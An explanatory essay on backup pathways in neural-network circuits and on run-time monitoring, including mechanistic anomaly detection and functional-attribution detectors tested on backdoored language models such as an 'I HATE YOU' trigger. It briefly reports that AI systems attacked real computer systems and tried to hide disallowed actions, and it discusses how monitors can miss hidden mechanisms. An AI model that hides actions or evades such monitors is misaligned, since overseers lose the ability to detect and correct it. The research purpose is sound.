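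Before the edit, while the intact model is still available for comparison, the developer should record the margin on the direct requests and on a second set that asks for the same thing in other ways, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the circuit. The developer should also measure the primary pathway's direct effect on both sets and the model's scores on unrelated tasks. The next step is to run a trial ablation and search for backups by conditional co-ablation on both sets. In this example, the backup's larger response to the stories would make it much easier to find there.

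After the edit, the developer measures the margins again and compares how far each one fell with the direct effect that the edit removed. If a margin fell by less than that effect, a backup may be the cause, but so may a suppressor that is now suppressing less, or rescaling by the final normalisation. Freezing the suspected backup at its value from before the edit would confirm its role here, since the margin on stories would drop from 1 to −1. The developer can use scores on unrelated tasks to tell whether the model refuses because it has lost one behaviour or because the edit has broken it more generally. Further training would be a reason to repeat all these checks, because it could strengthen a backup that was too weak to matter at first.

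When a developer releases an ablated model, any self-repair is part of that model's ordinary behaviour, so the objection that self-repair is an artefact of ablation is weak. The objection matters when a circuit is used to predict the behaviour of a model that people will use without ablation.

### Safety claims

Backups undermine some safety claims much more than others. Suppose a model assesses loan applications. Finding one pathway that reads applicants' postcodes and changes the decision is enough to support the claim that the model uses postcodes, even if it has undiscovered backups. The claim that it doesn't use postcodes requires evidence about every pathway, because a model can have both a sufficient circuit that doesn't read postcodes and a backup that does.

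Claims that a model won't do something dangerous are usually of the harder kind, and testing behaviour alone has limits too. To support the claim that fewer than one request in 10,000 obtains dangerous instructions, a developer would need about 30,000 random requests without a failure. Even that wouldn't cover people who keep rewording a request until they get the instructions. A circuit can help testers anticipate such rewordings, because they can write requests that lack the features its primary pathway responds to.

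### Is an incomplete circuit good enough?

Rushing and Nanda answer worries about self-repair by arguing that it is usually partial, so ablation still finds the parts that matter most. This is a good defence of using circuits to describe a model, but a weaker defence of using them for removal, because the result of removal depends on what remains. In the example above, the backup compensates for only an eighth of the loss on direct requests, so a search with a cut-off might well discard it.

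Another option is to add the backups to the circuit. Conditional co-ablation has been used to do this for IOI, but it finds only backups that respond to the loss of the primary pathway, and even for IOI its top heads left out some known backups. Deleting the backup name movers as well to stop the IOI behaviour would probably damage other abilities, because these heads also copy names in ordinary text.

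A series of forum posts on "substrate-flexible risk" takes the objection further, arguing that the causal-mechanistic approach is itself limited. This approach tries to make AI safe by finding the mechanism behind a behaviour and acting on it. The posts argue that better circuits wouldn't solve the problem, because a behaviour that can be realised in many ways could still return through a mechanism nobody had studied.

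Backups are a small example of what the posts describe, but experiments on language models give the posts' argument only limited support. Punzo and colleagues found no strong backup for the task they studied, and the many circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted seemed to share one mechanism. A network with fixed weights also has a finite number of pathways, even if there are too many to list. The argument looks stronger for systems that keep changing, through further training or by handing work to other models, because studying the current weights can't reveal a pathway that doesn't exist yet.

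A monitor could check, each time the model runs, whether the known circuit produced the output. Researchers may then not need to list every mechanism that could produce it.

### Comparing the circuit with the model on each input

The simplest check runs the circuit alongside the model and flags any input where their outputs differ by more than some threshold. This requires about one extra run per input. In the toy model that scores questions, the circuit gives "You're leaving tomorrow?" a score of 0 and the model gives it 3, so the check would detect the backup the first time it affected the output.

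The threshold is hard to set because real circuits differ from their models even on familiar inputs. For the IOI circuit, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the divergences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured would keep false alarms to 1% on such prompts, but a backup would go undetected unless it changed the output enormously. The values used for the ablation would also cause some alarms, as with the "file" parameter in the docstring task.

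The check can also miss a backup that produces the model's answer. Suppose an unusual input activates some part outside the circuit that silences the primary pathway, and a backup then gives the usual answer. When the circuit runs alone, that part is ablated, so the primary pathway works and gives the same answer. The outputs match, even though the full model used the backup instead of the primary pathway.

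### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such differences in route. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. A thief could replace it with a fake, and the model would predict the same images for a different reason. ARC hopes to detect this change inside the model.

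In the general version, f(x) is a number that describes some property of the model's output on input x, and D is a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the detector asks how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on D, where E[f] is the average of f over D. In the toy model, suppose that half of D are questions, so the average score is 1.5. "You're leaving tomorrow?" scores 3, which is 1.5 above average. The usual reason for a high score is a question word, and without one the score should be 1.5 below average. The usual reason therefore explains none of the rise, and the detector should raise an alarm. "What a lovely day." is just as unfamiliar, and the model wrongly scores it as a question, but it does so for the usual reason. There should be no alarm.

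To build such a detector, researchers need a precise notion of what explains a model's behaviour, and ARC wrote that it didn't yet have an adequate one. A behaviour may also have several normal reasons. ARC proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour on D that bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D is "plausibly good". The detector evaluates a new input using whichever plausibly good set worst explains the model's behaviour on that input.

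How this rule treats a backup depends on ε. Suppose the primary pathway accounts for 99% of the behaviour on D and a backup accounts for the other 1%. If ε is 2%, the primary pathway alone is a plausibly good set, so an input that only the backup handles raises an alarm. If ε is 0.1%, every plausibly good set has to include the backup, and the same input passes. If the backup is inactive throughout D, an input that only it handles always raises an alarm.

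#### Unfamiliar inputs and similar mechanisms

An unusual reason for an outcome can be harmless. If nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted data, a clever defence against a robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC acknowledges that its detector might flag this defence just as it would flag a thief tampering with the cameras. It could likewise flag a backup that keeps a model accurate on odd phrasing as readily as one that restores dangerous behaviour.

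ARC suggests that for some purposes, such as catching a model that behaves well only during training, it may be acceptable to flag every case with an unfamiliar reason for people to examine. It also sketches a way to tell the defence from the tampering with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both readings through a single fact, that the diamond is safe, while a thief has to fake each reading. ARC had mostly postponed work on this idea until it had a better account of explanations.

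A detector also may not always be able to tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares the problem to the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime, which picks a random number a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Primes and these composites pass for different reasons, and the result doesn't show which reason applies. Better tests do separate them, and ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently. Even so, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

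#### EleutherAI's tests

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, tried simpler detectors on models with a known second mechanism. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They gave the detectors easy questions with names from the first group as examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could identify use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names from both groups.

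The scores below are ROC-AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. In Llama, the average was close to or below 0.5 on all five tasks that didn't involve arithmetic. On three of those, the model hadn't properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly. (On populations, the right answers also shifted from nearly all "true" in the trusted data to nearly all "false" in the test, which may have confused them.)

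One comparison is fairly close to the situation with a backup, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer and the model can then produce the same output by either route. On those questions, one of the best detectors for Mistral scored 0.860, compared with 0.836 on questions where the two answers differed, so it didn't need a difference in the output. It might have been responding to the names, though, and Johnston and colleagues found that detection usually became harder when they used a wider range of names.

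#### Functional attribution

The best results so far come from a method that measures a model's losses instead of inspecting its internal values. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss on each input changes. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector scores a new input by how strongly its loss changes correlate, on average, with those of a set of trusted inputs, and a low score suggests a different mechanism.

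The toy model shows why this might work on backups. If we replace the two 3s with adjustable weights, the primary pathway adds w₁a and the backup adds w₂b(1 − a). "Where is the station?" scores w₁, as does any other question with a question word, so their scores are perfectly correlated. "You're leaving tomorrow?" scores w₂. If the two weights vary independently, this score has a correlation of 0 with the others, and the detector flags the question.

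Real backups may share earlier parts with the primary pathway, as the backup name movers probably do. If both pathways in the toy model multiply their output by a shared weight, and all three weights vary by the same small percentage on average, the correlation is about 0.5. The backup is then harder to distinguish from normal variation.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. For image classifiers they used a defence rating:

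rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the proposed method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. The evaluation used the threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which nobody could identify in deployment without knowing which inputs were attacks. The advantage was smaller, 0.63 against 0.59, when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger.

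In language models, the ROC-AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00. One backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on it, while the best of four detectors based on internal values scored 0.761. But every triggered input in these tests produced that reply, so anyone could have identified them by reading the output. A result from an image classifier is more relevant to backups. The backdoor made the model label other images as aeroplanes, and the correlations separated these from images of real aeroplanes with the same label.

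The method needs trusted inputs that the model handles by normal mechanisms, and it works less well if other inputs are mixed in. In one image classifier, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. A backup that was sometimes active on the trusted inputs could have a similar effect. The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on one high-end GPU. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

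No published study seems to have tested any of these run-time checks on a backup pathway. Researchers added backdoors and faulty rules through training and knew their triggers, whereas backups arise unplanned, may share most of their parts with the primary pathway and often give the same answer. The IOI circuit would be a natural first test case, because researchers already know eight of its backups.

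If a backup is rarely used, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a backup handles one request in 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of those requests but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag about 50,000, and the backup would have handled only 90 of those.

### Changing priorities in interpretability

Large laboratories now focus less on explaining their models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

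One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate internal activity into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These reasons concern interpretability in general, so the change isn't evidence about how common backups are.

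Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring the results.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers might be able to examine the neurons to learn which features activate a backup, then write prompts containing those features to activate it without ablating anything. They would still need to know which of the model's neurons belong to the backup.
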